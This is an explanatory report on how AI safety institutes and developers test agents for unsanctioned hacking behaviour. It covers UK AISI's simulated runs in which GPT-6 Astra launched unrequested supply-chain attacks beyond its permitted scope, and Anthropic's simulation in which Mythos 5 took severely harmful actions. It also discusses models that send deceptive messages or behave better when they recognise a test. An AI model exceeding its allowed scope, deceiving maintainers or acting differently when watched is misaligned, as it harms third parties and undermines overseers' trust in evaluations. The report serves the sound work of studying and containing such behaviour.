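In September, UK AISI tested how often OpenAI's models would attempt an attack like the one in July. The Next Web reports that the institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off and simulated every action so that no real person or system could be affected. Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the permitted scope.

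This is a much safer way to study the problem. If an agent "sends" a deceptive message, another program can write the reply, and no maintainer has to recognise the deception. The institute can also repeat the same situation many times and change one detail at a time, such as whether the task has a solution. In July it had mostly one long sequence of actions by one agent, which was little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

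The figures are harder to interpret than they look. If the institute counted only completed attacks, the rate depends on how often a model tries as well as how often it succeeds:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

In an invented example, both models attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. They would then complete attacks in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs, almost the same as the published rates, even though they are equally willing to attack. Completed attacks matter most to a tester deciding how much containment a model needs, but a developer that wants to fix the training cares much more about whether the model tried.

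OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This and UK AISI's finding could both be true, since OpenAI describes results across many situations and UK AISI studied one kind of attack. Astra could be better behaved in general and still more dangerous when a hacking task leaves it few other options. Gooding also reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra exceeded its permitted scope in independent tests.

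Results can change sharply with the scenario. Anthropic built a simulation based on its own incidents and UK AISI's, with a hacking task that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In the simulated Hugging Face attack, the rate was zero for all three. In UK AISI's live test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of runs. Anthropic warns that its simulation probably overstates the rates because the program running it is designed to draw out bad behaviour.

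A simulation also can't show what a model would do if it knew that its actions were real. In every harmful run of Anthropic's hacking simulation, the model had correctly stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A model that attacks only in simulations would be much less dangerous than its score suggests. But Mythos 5 had made the same claim while attacking real systems on the internet, so testers can't assume that a model will recognise when its actions are real.

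Tests could also understate the risk. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual because it expects someone to examine the results. According to a September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The update says the results should be considered alongside findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

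A simulation convincing enough to avoid both problems is hard to make. A language model writes the messages from simulated people, and Anthropic notes that they may read that way. A program can also answer only as its designers expect, while a real maintainer may be careless or ask a friend to look at the code. Simulations can help testers compare models and find dangerous tendencies, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against real people.

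Testers can run most tests of hacking skill on a sealed network, without simulating the whole internet. They give the agent a solvable task and the tools it needs, then measure whether it succeeds. A simulated internet becomes useful when they want to know whether the agent would go beyond the task.

### Reviews that followed

On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the work remaining. On 12 October it set out its views on technical best practice for AI developers, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Its incident report had also announced an independent review by METR, though the two were still working out the review's scope. By late October, the review had not appeared in the institute's list of publications.

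Anthropic has signed a separate agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend. It can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Irregular is writing a paper on how to contain agents during hacking tests. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside testers.
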